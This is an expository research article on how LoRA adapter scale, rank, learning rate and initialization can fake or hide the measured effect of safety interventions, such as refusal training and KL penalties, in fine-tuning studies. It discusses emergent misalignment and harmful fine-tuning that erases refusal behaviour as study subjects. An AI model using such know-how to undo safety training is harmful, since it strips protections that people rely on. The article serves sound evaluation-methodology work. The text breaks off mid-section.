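# How LoRA adapter design can fake or hide the effect of safety interventions

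## What is tested when a safety intervention is trained through an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a large language model further without changing its original weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It adds a small set of new numbers, called an adapter, and adjusts only those. Most published tests of safety interventions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, use such adapters. A safety intervention is a change to the model or its training meant to make it behave more safely, such as adding examples in which the model refuses dangerous requests. To test one, researchers train one model with the intervention and another without it, then compare how often each misbehaves. But the adapter's form, scale and starting point also affect what the model learns, so a difference between the two models, or the lack of one, may be due more to the adapter than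 to the intervention.

### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix W₀ multiplies a list of numbers x to produce another list, W₀x. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) counts six such matrices in every block of GPT-3. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between words, and two are in the feed-forward part.

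Developers first set a model's weights by training it on a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Each step makes a small change to each trainable weight to reduce the error on the current examples, and the learning rate sets how large the steps are. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The total change to one weight matrix is called its update, ΔW. The usual measure of the update's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

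LoRA leaves W₀ alone and builds the update from two thin matrices, A and B. The output of the layer becomes

h = W₀x + sBAx, with s = α/r.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them to the full width of the output, and the scaling factor s multiplies the result. The experimenter chooses α and the rank r. Since ΔW = sBA, the adapter can change at most r independent directions in the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many.

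The widely used library documented in Hugging Face's *LoRA* fills A with random numbers and B with zeros by default. The product BA is then zero, so training begins at the original model, and the adapter has no effect until B changes. One of the two matrices has to start non-zero because, if both were zero, the gradients (the values that determine which way training moves each number) would also be zero and neither matrix would ever change, as *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains. Some variants start from other values, and a few of them change the original weights in the process.

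### What researchers test, and why through adapters

Researchers use LoRA mainly because it costs less than full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas LoRA can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 24 GB consumer card. A safety study may need dozens of runs to cover several interventions, data sets and random seeds, and few academic groups could afford that with full fine-tuning. Adapters are also easy to store, exchange and remove. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues for LoRA partly on the grounds that a single server can hold many adapters over one unchanged base model. Experimenters can also switch the adapter off and compare against the original model without using extra memory.

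One kind of safety intervention is refusal training, which adds training examples in which the model declines harmful requests. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on professional subjects such as medicine and law, starting from seven base models that had no refusal behaviour. Harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time when the adapters were trained without safety data and 1.4% of the time when safety data was included.

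Penalties add a term to the training objective that makes some kinds of change expensive. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested one of the commonest, in which the training minimises

L = L_CE(θ) + λ·D_KL(θ, θ₀).

Here L_CE is the ordinary error on the examples, D_KL measures how far the predictions of the trained model θ have drifted from those of the original θ₀, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The training program gets the original model's predictions by running the same model with its adapter switched off.

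Other interventions work on activations, the intermediate results inside the network. Researchers look for a direction in activation space that corresponds to an unwanted concept or trait and intervene on it during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one such method, Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), which removes labelled concept directions from the activations. Kaczér and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding an "evil" direction during training so that training pushes the weights less towards producing it themselves.

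Finally, defences against harmful fine-tuning are meant to keep a safe model safe when somebody trains it on bad or carelessly chosen data. SafeLoRA, for example, takes a finished adapter and projects parts of its update onto a subspace derived from the weight difference between an aligned model and its unaligned predecessor.

### The quantity wanted

Each test is meant to measure the effect of the intervention, which is H₀ − H₁. H₀ is the rate of harmful behaviour after training without the intervention, and H₁ is the rate after training that is identical except that it includes the intervention.

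"All else equal" is ambiguous. It can mean equal settings, with the same data, rank, α, learning rate and number of steps. Even these settings often differ between published papers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original tests of SafeLoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA, differed in the layers they adapted, the rank, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the harmful questions and the judge.

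A comparison can also hold learning equal, so that both models have acquired the task to the same degree. Equal settings do not guarantee this, because many interventions slow training down. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for comparing models at the same capability goal, and one of their results shows why. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems. The best plain LoRA model solved 68.5% of the test problems and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the safety prompts. The safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers to only 2.5%, but it had lost much of what the training taught, solving 49.7% of the problems compared with 45.9% before any fine-tuning. The most accurate SafeLoRA version solved 67.8% and gave 3.2% harmful answers. This version is much better evidence for SafeLoRA, because it is almost as good at mathematics as the plain LoRA model and gives harmful answers less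 than half as often. With Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions, however, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and raised harm.

A confound is a difference between the compared conditions, other than the intervention, that could explain the result. The obvious candidate here is the size of the update. If the intervention itself shrinks the update, a statistician might object that the smaller update is a mediator, part of how the intervention works, rather than a confound. The claim that training with a penalty produced a safer model holds either way. The stronger claim, which is usually what makes a paper interesting, is that the penalty stops the model from acquiring a harmful trait. That claim fails if any other way of training less would have had the same effect.

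### Faked and masked effects

An effect is faked when the measured drop in harmful behaviour is real, but changing the adapter or its training settings without the intervention would produce about the same drop. An effect is masked when the intervention works, but the adapter or its settings keep the experiment from showing it. The following table illustrates both cases with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Run | Update size | Harmful answers |
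|---|---|---|---|
| Faked | No penalty, usual learning rate | 4.0 | 20% |
| Faked | Penalty, usual learning rate | 2.0 | 8% |
| Faked | No penalty, lower learning rate | 2.0 | 9% |
| Masked | No intervention, low learning rate | 0.4 | 3% |
| Masked | Intervention, low learning rate | 0.4 | 2% |
| Masked | No intervention, tenfold learning rate | 4.0 | 20% |
| Masked | Intervention, tenfold learning rate | 4.0 | 5% |

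In the faked example, a researcher who did only the two runs at the usual learning rate would report that the penalty cut harmful answers from 20% to 8%. But the penalty also halved the update, and a run that used a lower learning rate to get the same halved update gave 9%. So 11 points of the 12-point drop occur without the penalty when the update is equally small. The remaining point is too small to interpret, because with 500 test questions per run, the standard error of the difference between 8% and 9% is about 1.8 points. If another team later trained the penalised model for longer to recover its task performance, the harmful answers would return too.

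In the masked example, the untreated adapter learned almost nothing from the harmful data. It misbehaves 3% of the time, so even a perfect intervention could lower that rate by at most 3 percentage points, and the observed drop of 1 point looks like a failure. At ten times the learning rate, the same intervention prevents three quarters of the harmful answers.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in one experiment, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance by about as much as a safety intervention did. After all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat were trained on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, the model complied with 15.96% of harmful requests. Replaying safety examples during training lowered this to 4.81%. Without any safety data, a better choice of learning rate, batch size and similar settings lowered it to 4.62%,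 with a higher score for following instructions, and replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it to 3.72%. Anyone who compared undefended full fine-tuning with a defended adapter would therefore credit the defence with a drop that the adapter can produce alone. Part of that drop may be a general tendency to refuse, since the LoRA model's score on harmless prompts also fell, from 80.5 to 73.3.

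The effect of the penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested is harder to interpret. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow harmful task. The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 4.01% to 0.38%. It also halved the behaviour the model was directly trained on, from 51.6% to 25.7%, and in a separate test it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators, where ordinary training reached 30 to 38% accuracy. These results suggest that the penalty reduces learning overall, but it does not block all learning, since the penalised model learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better than the unpenalised one. Mixing selected safety examples into the insecure code reduced misaligned answers to general questions about as much (to 0.30%) but left the trained behaviour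 at 52.8%, so reduced learning cannot easily explain that result. Each of these scores comes from a single run with a single adapter recipe.

A learning rate that is too low can mask an intervention's effect. LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often carry over the full fine-tuning rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly. In a safety experiment, the same mistake would leave the model trained without the intervention with little wrong with it, so the intervention would have little to correct.

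### Three ways an adapter can mislead

An adapter's design affects how far training moves the model's weights from their original values. Kim and colleagues found that harmful answers become more frequent as this distance grows. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rises to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and proposes a lower rate as a mitigation. Some of a defence's measured protection can therefore come from a low learning rate. *Surgery* (2026), which presents a defence against harmful fine-tuning, reports its strongest protection at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, where the model also learned its task less well. The learning rate can also change the result when training methods are compared. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning was inconclusive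 until the learning rate was tuned for each method, after which the two were judged equivalent.

Besides distance, the adapter's design affects which solution training finds. Two updates that fit the training examples equally well may make the model behave differently on other questions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* identifies "intruder dimensions" in LoRA-trained weights, which are prominent new directions that fully fine-tuned weights lack. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can also affect safety behaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B became broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code through LoRA, but not under full fine-tuning on the same data. If this holds for other models, some interventions tested only through adapters may be treating a problem that the adapter helped to create.

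The design also determines what stays frozen. A standard adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it may undo the intervention's effect. Layers without an adapter cannot change, and some designs also fix A or B, which confines training to directions chosen in advance. The choice of layers matters even among adapters of about equal size. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less well than similarly sized adapters on the feed-forward matrices. If a harmful behaviour depends on changes in layers that a study left frozen, the untreated model will not acquire it, and the intervention will again have nothing to prevent.

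## How scaling, learning rate and starting values set the size of the update

The learning rate, the scaling factor, the rank and the starting values of A and B all affect how far an adapter moves a model from its original weights. Two experiments with the same data and learning rate can therefore end with updates of very different sizes. A few lines of algebra for the first training step show how each setting affects the update.

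### The first step from B = 0

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix. It has d rows and k columns, like the matrix itself. Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent would change the weights by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. An adapter adds sBA to the frozen weights, so the chain rule gives

gradient for A = sBᵀG, and gradient for B = sGAᵀ.

In the default setup B starts at zero. The gradient for A is then zero as well, so A keeps its random starting value A₀ during the first step, while B moves from zero to −ηsGA₀ᵀ. Multiplying the new B by A₀ and by s gives the first update:

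ΔW = −ηs²GA₀ᵀA₀.

The scaling factor s multiplies both the gradient that reaches B and the adapter's output, so doubling s quadruples the first step. The matrix A₀ᵀA₀ restricts the step to the r input directions spanned by the rows of A₀.

To see how the rank enters, suppose that the entries of A₀ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². On average A₀ᵀA₀ is then rσ² times the identity matrix. Since s = α/r,

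expected ΔW = −ηs²rσ²G = −ησ²(α²/r)G.

The usual default sets σ² from the number of columns k, so σ² does not depend on the rank. With α fixed, the expected first step of a rank-64 adapter is therefore one eighth as large as that of a rank-8 adapter.

Almost everyone trains language models with Adam or a close relative of it, however, and Adam changes this result. It divides the gradient of each trainable number by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step only the sign survives, so every entry of B moves by η, however large or small its gradient was. The simplest case is a gradient of rank one, G = uvᵀ, which is what a single token produces: v is the layer's input and u is the error at its output. B then becomes −η·sign(u)·sign(A₀v)ᵀ, and the updated layer's response to the input v changes by

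ΔW·v = −ηs·‖A₀v‖₁·sign(u).

‖A₀v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of r random numbers, so it grows in proportion to r. The change in the response is therefore proportional to s·r, which equals α. The table compares the two optimizers under three rules for choosing s.

| Rule for s | s at rank 8 | s at rank 64 | First step at rank 64 relative to rank 8, gradient descent | The same, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
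| α/r, with α fixed at 16 | 2 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 1 |
| α/r, with α = r | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| α/√r, with α fixed at 16 | 5.7 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |

Under Adam with α fixed, the first updates at ranks 8 and 64 are similar in size. With α = r, the update at rank 64 is eight times as large as at rank 8 for the same learning rate. Both conventions are common. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes one group of papers that holds α at 32 or 64 for every rank and another that sets it to r or 2r. If a safety study in the second group finds more harmful behaviour at higher ranks, either the larger step size or the adapter's greater capacity could explain the result. The same ambiguity affects the dispute over whether subliminal learning, the passing of a trait between models through seemingly unrelated data, depends on rank.

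The Adam figures in the table describe the part of the update that acts on v. The Frobenius norm also includes the effect of A₀'s random rows on every other input, and this random part dominates while r is far below k. The norm of the first Adam step is then roughly proportional to s√r. With α = r, rank 64 has a norm about 2.8 times that of rank 8, but its effect on v is eight times as large. Two adapters of different rank can therefore have equal norms but quite different effects on the training data, which complicates any control that matches update sizes across ranks.

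After the first step A moves too, and the product BA gains a term proportional to η². *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the best learning rate for training as a whole. If s is the same at every rank, the best rate is proportional to 1/√r, so rank 64 needs a rate about 2.8 times lower than rank 8. The first step alone would suggest a rate eight times lower. The η² term would explain the difference, because dividing the rate by √8 makes that term eight times smaller. If s is proportional to 1/r, the best rate does not depend on the rank.

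### Scaling factor and learning rate are not quite interchangeable

Researchers often treat s and η as interchangeable. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) works out exactly when they are. If B starts at zero, multiplying s by c under Adam gives the same training run, apart from rounding, as keeping s fixed and multiplying only B's learning rate by c. Under plain gradient descent, B's learning rate has to be multiplied by c² instead, which matches the s² in the first step. LoRA+, a variant that gives B a higher learning rate than A, is therefore equivalent to using a larger scaling factor.

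An equivalent adjustment can also involve both matrices. Under Adam, multiplying s by 16 has the same effect as multiplying both learning rates by 4 and the starting values of A by 4. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a small five-layer network. Every combination that satisfied the rule produced the same loss curve, while raising the learning rate fourfold without the other adjustments gave clearly different updates.

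An ordinary learning rate applies to both A and B, so raising it differs from raising s. Sweeps in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) suggest that this difference matters in practice. The sweeps started from α = 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the best rate for full fine-tuning in that study, and raised one setting at a time. The best multiple was substantially larger for α than for the learning rate, which the paper takes as a sign that training is more stable when α is raised instead. With the learning rate held at typical full fine-tuning values, the best α was 256 or more in all four settings tested. On this view, LoRA's well-known need for high learning rates comes from setting α too low.

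Knowing that a safety experiment used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning is of little use without knowing α. An adapter with α = 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ may barely learn the harmful data, which would hide an intervention's effect. Adjusting the learning rate to compensate for a change in α, or the reverse, matches two runs only approximately.

### Variants of LoRA

Several published LoRA variants change the adapter's scale, starting values or form. rsLoRA changes only the scaling factor s, from α/r to α/√r. At the same α, this multiplies the adapter's output by √r, which is 4 at rank 16 and about 11 at rank 128.

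PiSSA sets the starting values of A and B using the singular value decomposition of W₀, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ ordered by their size σᵢ. It takes the r largest pieces and puts √σᵢuᵢ in the columns of B and √σᵢvᵢᵀ in the rows of A. The idea is that the largest pieces carry the most important parts of what the model has learned. MiLoRA does the same with the r smallest pieces, to disturb existing knowledge as little as possible.

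LoRA-GA decomposes the gradient G instead of the weights. It measures G on a sample of the training data, then fills A with the first r input directions of the decomposition and B with the next r output directions. This is meant to make the adapter's first step resemble that of full fine-tuning. PiSSA, MiLoRA and LoRA-GA all start with a non-zero product of B and A, so each subtracts that product from the frozen weights to keep the model's initial behaviour unchanged.

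DoRA changes the form of the update. It separates each column of the weight matrix into a length and a direction:

W = m ⊙ (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖,

where the norm is taken column by column and m is a trainable list of column lengths. Training starts with m equal to the column lengths of W₀, so the model again begins unchanged, and B and A adjust only the directions.

Starting values affect the step size because a non-zero B lets A change from the first step. The first change to the weights is then roughly s(B₀·δA + δB·A₀), where s is the scaling factor and δA and δB are the optimizer's steps in each matrix. Adam makes the entries of δA and δB about the size of the learning rate η whatever the gradient, so larger values in B₀ and A₀ produce a larger change at the same learning rate. PiSSA therefore has a bigger first step than MiLoRA, because it fills B₀ and A₀ from the largest singular values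 and MiLoRA uses the smallest. Published comparisons sometimes also use different scaling factors. Lee and colleagues point out that the original MiLoRA experiments used 2 for plain LoRA and 1 for MiLoRA and PiSSA.

### Larger updates or better directions

PiSSA's original paper credited its gains to the directions it starts from. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gains come from larger updates. Part of their case is a growth law for the average squared entry of ΔW after t steps:

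average squared entry ≈ r(kσ_A⁴ + dσ_B⁴)·η²σ_G²·t.

σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the starting values, and σ_G² is the variance of the gradient's entries. Under the same assumptions, full fine-tuning gives η²σ_G²·t, so the factor in front measures how much more slowly the adapter moves. For plain LoRA with σ_A² = 1/k and B = 0, the factor is r/k. At rank 16, in a matrix with 4,096 columns, that is 1/256, which makes the update's norm one sixteenth of that from full fine-tuning. PiSSA raises both variances, so its update grows faster. The law assumes plain gradient descent and treats the gradient as fresh random noise at every step. Real gradients point in similar directions for many steps, so the law is more reliable for identifying which settings matter than for predicting the size of a particular update.

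Experiments with an adapter called LoRAM give more direct evidence. Its starting directions are sine waves of different frequencies, generated without using the model's singular vectors and scaled so that the starting product is about as large as PiSSA's. Llama-2-7B was trained on mathematics problems with each adapter and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At rank 128, the model solved 40.3% of the problems with plain LoRA, 51.5% with PiSSA, 51.1% with LoRAM and 50.4% with rsLoRA, which keeps LoRA's random start and only enlarges the scaling factor. At rank 16, both LoRAM (40.3%) and rsLoRA (39.0%) beat PiSSA (37.7%).

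A further test kept the exact size of each method's starting values and replaced only the directions with sine waves. Averaged over four test sets and two ranks, PiSSA's score fell from 25.0 to 24.3 and MiLoRA's rose from 21.1 to 21.2. If singular vectors of the weights held special information about how to adapt the model, discarding them should have reduced performance more than this. LoRA-GA's score, however, fell from 27.4 to 23.6, a drop almost as large as the original gap between PiSSA and MiLoRA.

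Zhang and colleagues reply that LoRA-GA's advantage still comes from magnitude, because its directions are the ones that make the adapter's first gradients as large as possible. But this changes the claim, because if a direction counts as a source of magnitude whenever the gradient along it is large, then a good direction and a large update are no longer competing explanations, and it is hard to say what result could count against the theory. The narrower claim, that PiSSA's directions add little beyond their size, is well supported.

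A larger update also does not always improve results. Adding rsLoRA's scaling to LoRA-GA raised its GSM8K score from 45.7% to 51.5% at rank 16, but lowered it from 54.4% to 53.6% at rank 128. Every method in the main language comparison used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If that was too low for plain LoRA, anything that enlarged the update would have looked like an improvement, and a higher learning rate might have worked just as well.

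### What happens when every method gets its own learning rate

Lee and colleagues tested this possibility on plain LoRA and nine variants. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics at rank 128 and varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude, with three runs at each point. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for four of the methods at four of the rates.

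| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.5 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.4 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 49.6 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 43.8 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 40.8 | 40.2 | 38.7 | 27.2 |

A researcher who tested only one learning rate could conclude that either PiSSA or LoRA is clearly better. PiSSA beats LoRA by almost 17 points at the lowest rate and trails it by nearly 6 at 2 × 10⁻⁴. PiSSA does best at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and their scores at those rates differ by 0.2 points. The best scores of all ten methods lie within 0.84 points of one another.

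Lee and colleagues also tested plain LoRA and four of the variants on larger models, and the pattern held. Once tuned, the best and worst methods differed by 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, 0.43 and 1.75 points for Llama-2-7B on mathematics and code, and 1.81 points for Llama-2-13B on mathematics. Across ranks from 4 to 256, the largest gap was 2.15 points. Some small differences depended on the rank. On Gemma, for example, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below but led by 0.33 points at rank 256.

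Most of the literature could not have revealed this. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers that proposed LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate. Only one of the 64 tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. Lee and colleagues counted a learning rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values for the plain LoRA baseline, so papers that tuned their own method but copied the baseline's settings from earlier work did not qualify. These papers are about adapter design, so the count does not show how often safety studies use one fixed learning rate.

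Lee and colleagues explain the different best learning rates by the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the trainable numbers change. The largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures the sharpest bend. For a loss shaped like a simple bowl, gradient descent is efficient at learning rates between 1/λ and 2/λ and diverges above 2/λ. The gradient formulas suggest that starting values affect this curvature. A change in A reaches the weights through sB, so larger values in B make the loss bend more sharply as A changes. PiSSA's larger starting values in B would therefore both increase its step size and lower the learning rate at which its steps become too big.

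The measurements roughly fit this account. At the start of training, PiSSA's largest eigenvalue was about ten times that of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. MiLoRA's eigenvalue was about twice plain LoRA's, and its best rate was 3.2 times lower. LoRA-GA's eigenvalue was up to 100 times as large, but its best rate was only about 18 times lower. PiSSA's behaviour at very high rates fits less well. If initial curvature alone determined which rates work, PiSSA should have failed first, but on Llama-2-7B at 1.1 × 10⁻³ it still solved 27.8% of the mathematics problems and 26.9% of the coding problems, while each of the other methods collapsed on at least one of the two tasks. A rough fit may be the most we can expect, because curvature changes during training and the theory describes gradient descent, while these experiments used Adam.

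He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached much the same result with 20 variants in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁶, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. At 10⁻⁴, the best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and plain LoRA scored 75.51%. They explain that plain LoRA starts with very small gradients, so it needs a high learning rate, a large scaling factor or many steps to move its weights far enough. LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about 100 times larger, so it can learn under settings that barely change plain LoRA's weights.

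The number of steps had a similar effect. With the data fixed, larger batches mean fewer steps, and at a batch size of 256 plain LoRA's score fell from 72.7% to 65.3%, while LoRA-GA's stayed about the same. In safety work, data sets of harmful examples are often small, and a short run at an ordinary learning rate may leave plain LoRA in the range where the choice of adapter changes the result most.

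He and colleagues used a single random seed, rank 8 and α = 16 throughout, so their 0.08-point difference is effectively a tie. Lee and colleagues fixed s at 1, partly because they treated tuning the learning rate as equivalent to tuning s. The two are only approximately equivalent. They also name a possible exception, LoRA-One, a successor to LoRA-GA whose own paper reported an advantage of about 2% after searching thoroughly over learning rates. Both studies measured how well models learned a task, but models whose adapters produce the same mathematics score could still differ in how often they comply with harmful requests.

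### Can a winning adapter reveal how a model is organised?

Adapter benchmarks are sometimes also interpreted more ambitiously, as experiments on the internal geometry of language models.

1. Each adapter design restricts the form of the update, so it embodies a hypothesis about which changes to the weights are useful. PiSSA's hypothesis is that the useful directions are the model's largest singular directions.
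2. If the hypothesis is right, the adapter should learn better than a rival with the same number of trainable parameters, because it wastes none of them on useless changes.
3. Some designs do beat their rivals. PiSSA's authors, for instance, reported an improvement of around 10% over plain LoRA on GSM8K.
4. Nothing else that differs between the adapters explains the win.
5. So the model is probably organised in the way that the winning design assumes.

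The first premise is reasonable, although an adapter's starting point restricts it much less than its form does. PiSSA trains both A and B, so it can leave its initial directions as soon as training begins. A design that freezes its directions and trains only their strengths is a stricter test of the hypothesis behind it. The second premise depends on the optimizer finding useful changes equally easily under both designs, which is doubtful when their best learning rates differ by a factor of ten.

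The tuned comparisons weaken the third premise most. Once each method has a suitable learning rate, most of the wins shrink to a point or two, and some reverse when the rank changes. Raising the learning rate does not change a model's geometry, so a ranking of methods that flips between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ is poor evidence about that geometry.

LoRAM's sine waves are evidence against the fourth premise. They are unrelated to any particular model's singular vectors, yet at equal size they did almost as well as PiSSA's directions. Some other property that the two starting points share, most obviously their size, is therefore enough to explain PiSSA's win. DoRA raises a similar doubt, because its separate lengths and directions might match something real in the model or might just be easier for Adam to adjust. Comparing DoRA with LoRA under plain gradient descent would help distinguish these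 explanations.

The argument can still be made more carefully, using gains that persist after tuning, at matched update size and on more than one model. Preferably, the tests would also be unlike the training data, where learning faster is less likely to help. LoRA-GA's loss of 3.8 points when sine waves replaced its directions is evidence of this kind, but it concerns the gradient of a particular task and is weak evidence of how the model stores knowledge in general. The same standard applies to a safety method that confines an adapter to supposedly safe directions. If the restricted adapter misbehaves less, the reason may be that the directions are safe or that the restriction made the update smaller.

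### Equal starting sizes, different directions

The best evidence that starting directions matter in their own right comes from work on forgetting. Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on several tasks one after another, then measured its performance on all of them. Forgetting is relevant to safety because later fine-tuning can erase refusal training, although these experiments did not test refusals.

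SLICE extends LoRA-GA. It measures the gradients of the new task and the earlier tasks. If a step that helps the new task would harm the earlier ones, SLICE removes some or all of the conflicting part from the new task's gradient. It then builds A and B from what remains. The study takes account of Zhang and colleagues' argument about magnitude by rescaling the starting values of SLICE, LoRA-GA and LoRAM to the same size, but it leaves plain LoRA at its smaller default. The table gives the average final score over all the tasks in each sequence at rank 64, with SLICE removing all of the conflict. The tasks in the three "opposed" sequences have gradients that conflict as much as possible.

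| Task sequence | Plain LoRA (not rescaled) | LoRAM | LoRA-GA | SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| G2 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| TRACE | 10.3 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Opposed 1 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 17.6 | 29.5 |
| Opposed 2 | 25.1 | 31.6 | 16.5 | 14.2 |
| Opposed 3 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 16.6 |

SLICE builds its starting values in the same way as LoRA-GA, except that it also removes conflicts, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that removal. SLICE finished almost 12 points higher on the first opposed sequence, but its average lead over all six sequences is only 1.6 points, and it did worse than every other method on the second opposed sequence. LoRA-GA and LoRAM also started at equal size, and their results differed more. LoRA-GA finished 27 points ahead of LoRAM on G2 and 15 points behind it on the second opposed sequence. If these gaps are real, the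 starting directions strongly affect what a model retains, and the effect depends on the tasks.

It is uncertain how much of each gap is real. The experiments used one model and one learning rate, 10⁻⁴, and the paper names only one random seed, 42. On the third opposed sequence, the final score was 10.0 with half of the conflict removed, 22.6 with three quarters removed and 16.6 with all of it removed. A smooth effect of the method is unlikely to produce that pattern, so run-to-run variation may be as large as many of the differences in the table.

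Scale also affected the comparison. When Pasquali and colleagues raised α from 1 to 2 for the version of SLICE that removes half the conflict, its final score on the third opposed sequence fell from 26.1 to 10.0. They say that α leaves task retention nearly unchanged, which fits the other two sequences they tried, where the final score fell by less than 2 points, but not this one. Equal starting values also do not guarantee equal updates, because the adapter can move further in directions where the gradient is large. LoRA-GA is designed to choose such directions, and SLICE keeps most of them. To attribute a result to the directions alone, an experiment would have to tune the learning rate for each starting point and compare both the starting values and the updates at the end of training.

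## Implicit bias: which solution an adapter finds among those that fit

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to find one kind of solution when many fit the data. It matters for safety experiments because they often test behaviour that the training examples do not specify. For instance, examples of insecure code do not specify how the model should answer a medical question.

### Fit, capacity and size

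A model with two weights shows how solutions that fit the same training data can differ on new inputs. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 0.5) and a target of 1. Any weights with w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly, including (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0). Gradient descent from zero reaches (0.8, 0.4) because every step is a multiple of the input, which keeps w₁ twice as large as w₂. For a new input of (0, 1), the model predicts 0.4 with these weights and 0 with weights (1, 0).

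Limited capacity cannot explain this difference, because the same model can represent both solutions. Capacity would explain it if the model had no w₂ and so could not represent both, just as a rank-8 adapter cannot represent a rank-20 update. Update size also explains little, because the norms of the two solutions, 0.89 and 1, differ much less than their predictions do. Two runs with updates of the same size may therefore have learned different things.

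Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, ran an experiment that separated implicit bias from capacity. They tried to recover a 50 by 50 matrix X of rank 2 from 300 linear measurements, too few to determine it. Training the entries of X directly gave a matrix that fit the measurements but differed from the true X. They then wrote X as UUᵀ, with U also 50 by 50, so the factorization ruled out none of the candidate matrices. Gradient descent on U, with small steps and a start near zero, fit the measurements equally well and came close to the true X.

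These experiments are relevant to adapters because LoRA also trains a product of two matrices. Li and colleagues point out that recovering a matrix from linear measurements is the same problem as training LoRA on a single linear layer.

### Results from matrix factorization

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training the factors leads to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) as the steps and starting values shrink towards zero. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their order of multiplication does not matter. Larger steps or starting values led to other solutions. Minimising the nuclear norm favours matrices made of a few strong pieces. Training X directly from zero leads instead to the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which tends to spread the change over many weak pieces.

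Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found evidence against the conjecture. They filled in the missing entries of 100 by 100 matrices. When they supplied few entries, training the factors gave matrices of lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, but with a higher nuclear norm. They suspect that no single norm describes the bias, so they worked out how each singular value σ changes during training. For a product of two matrices,

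dσ/dt = 2σ × (strength of the gradient along that singular direction).

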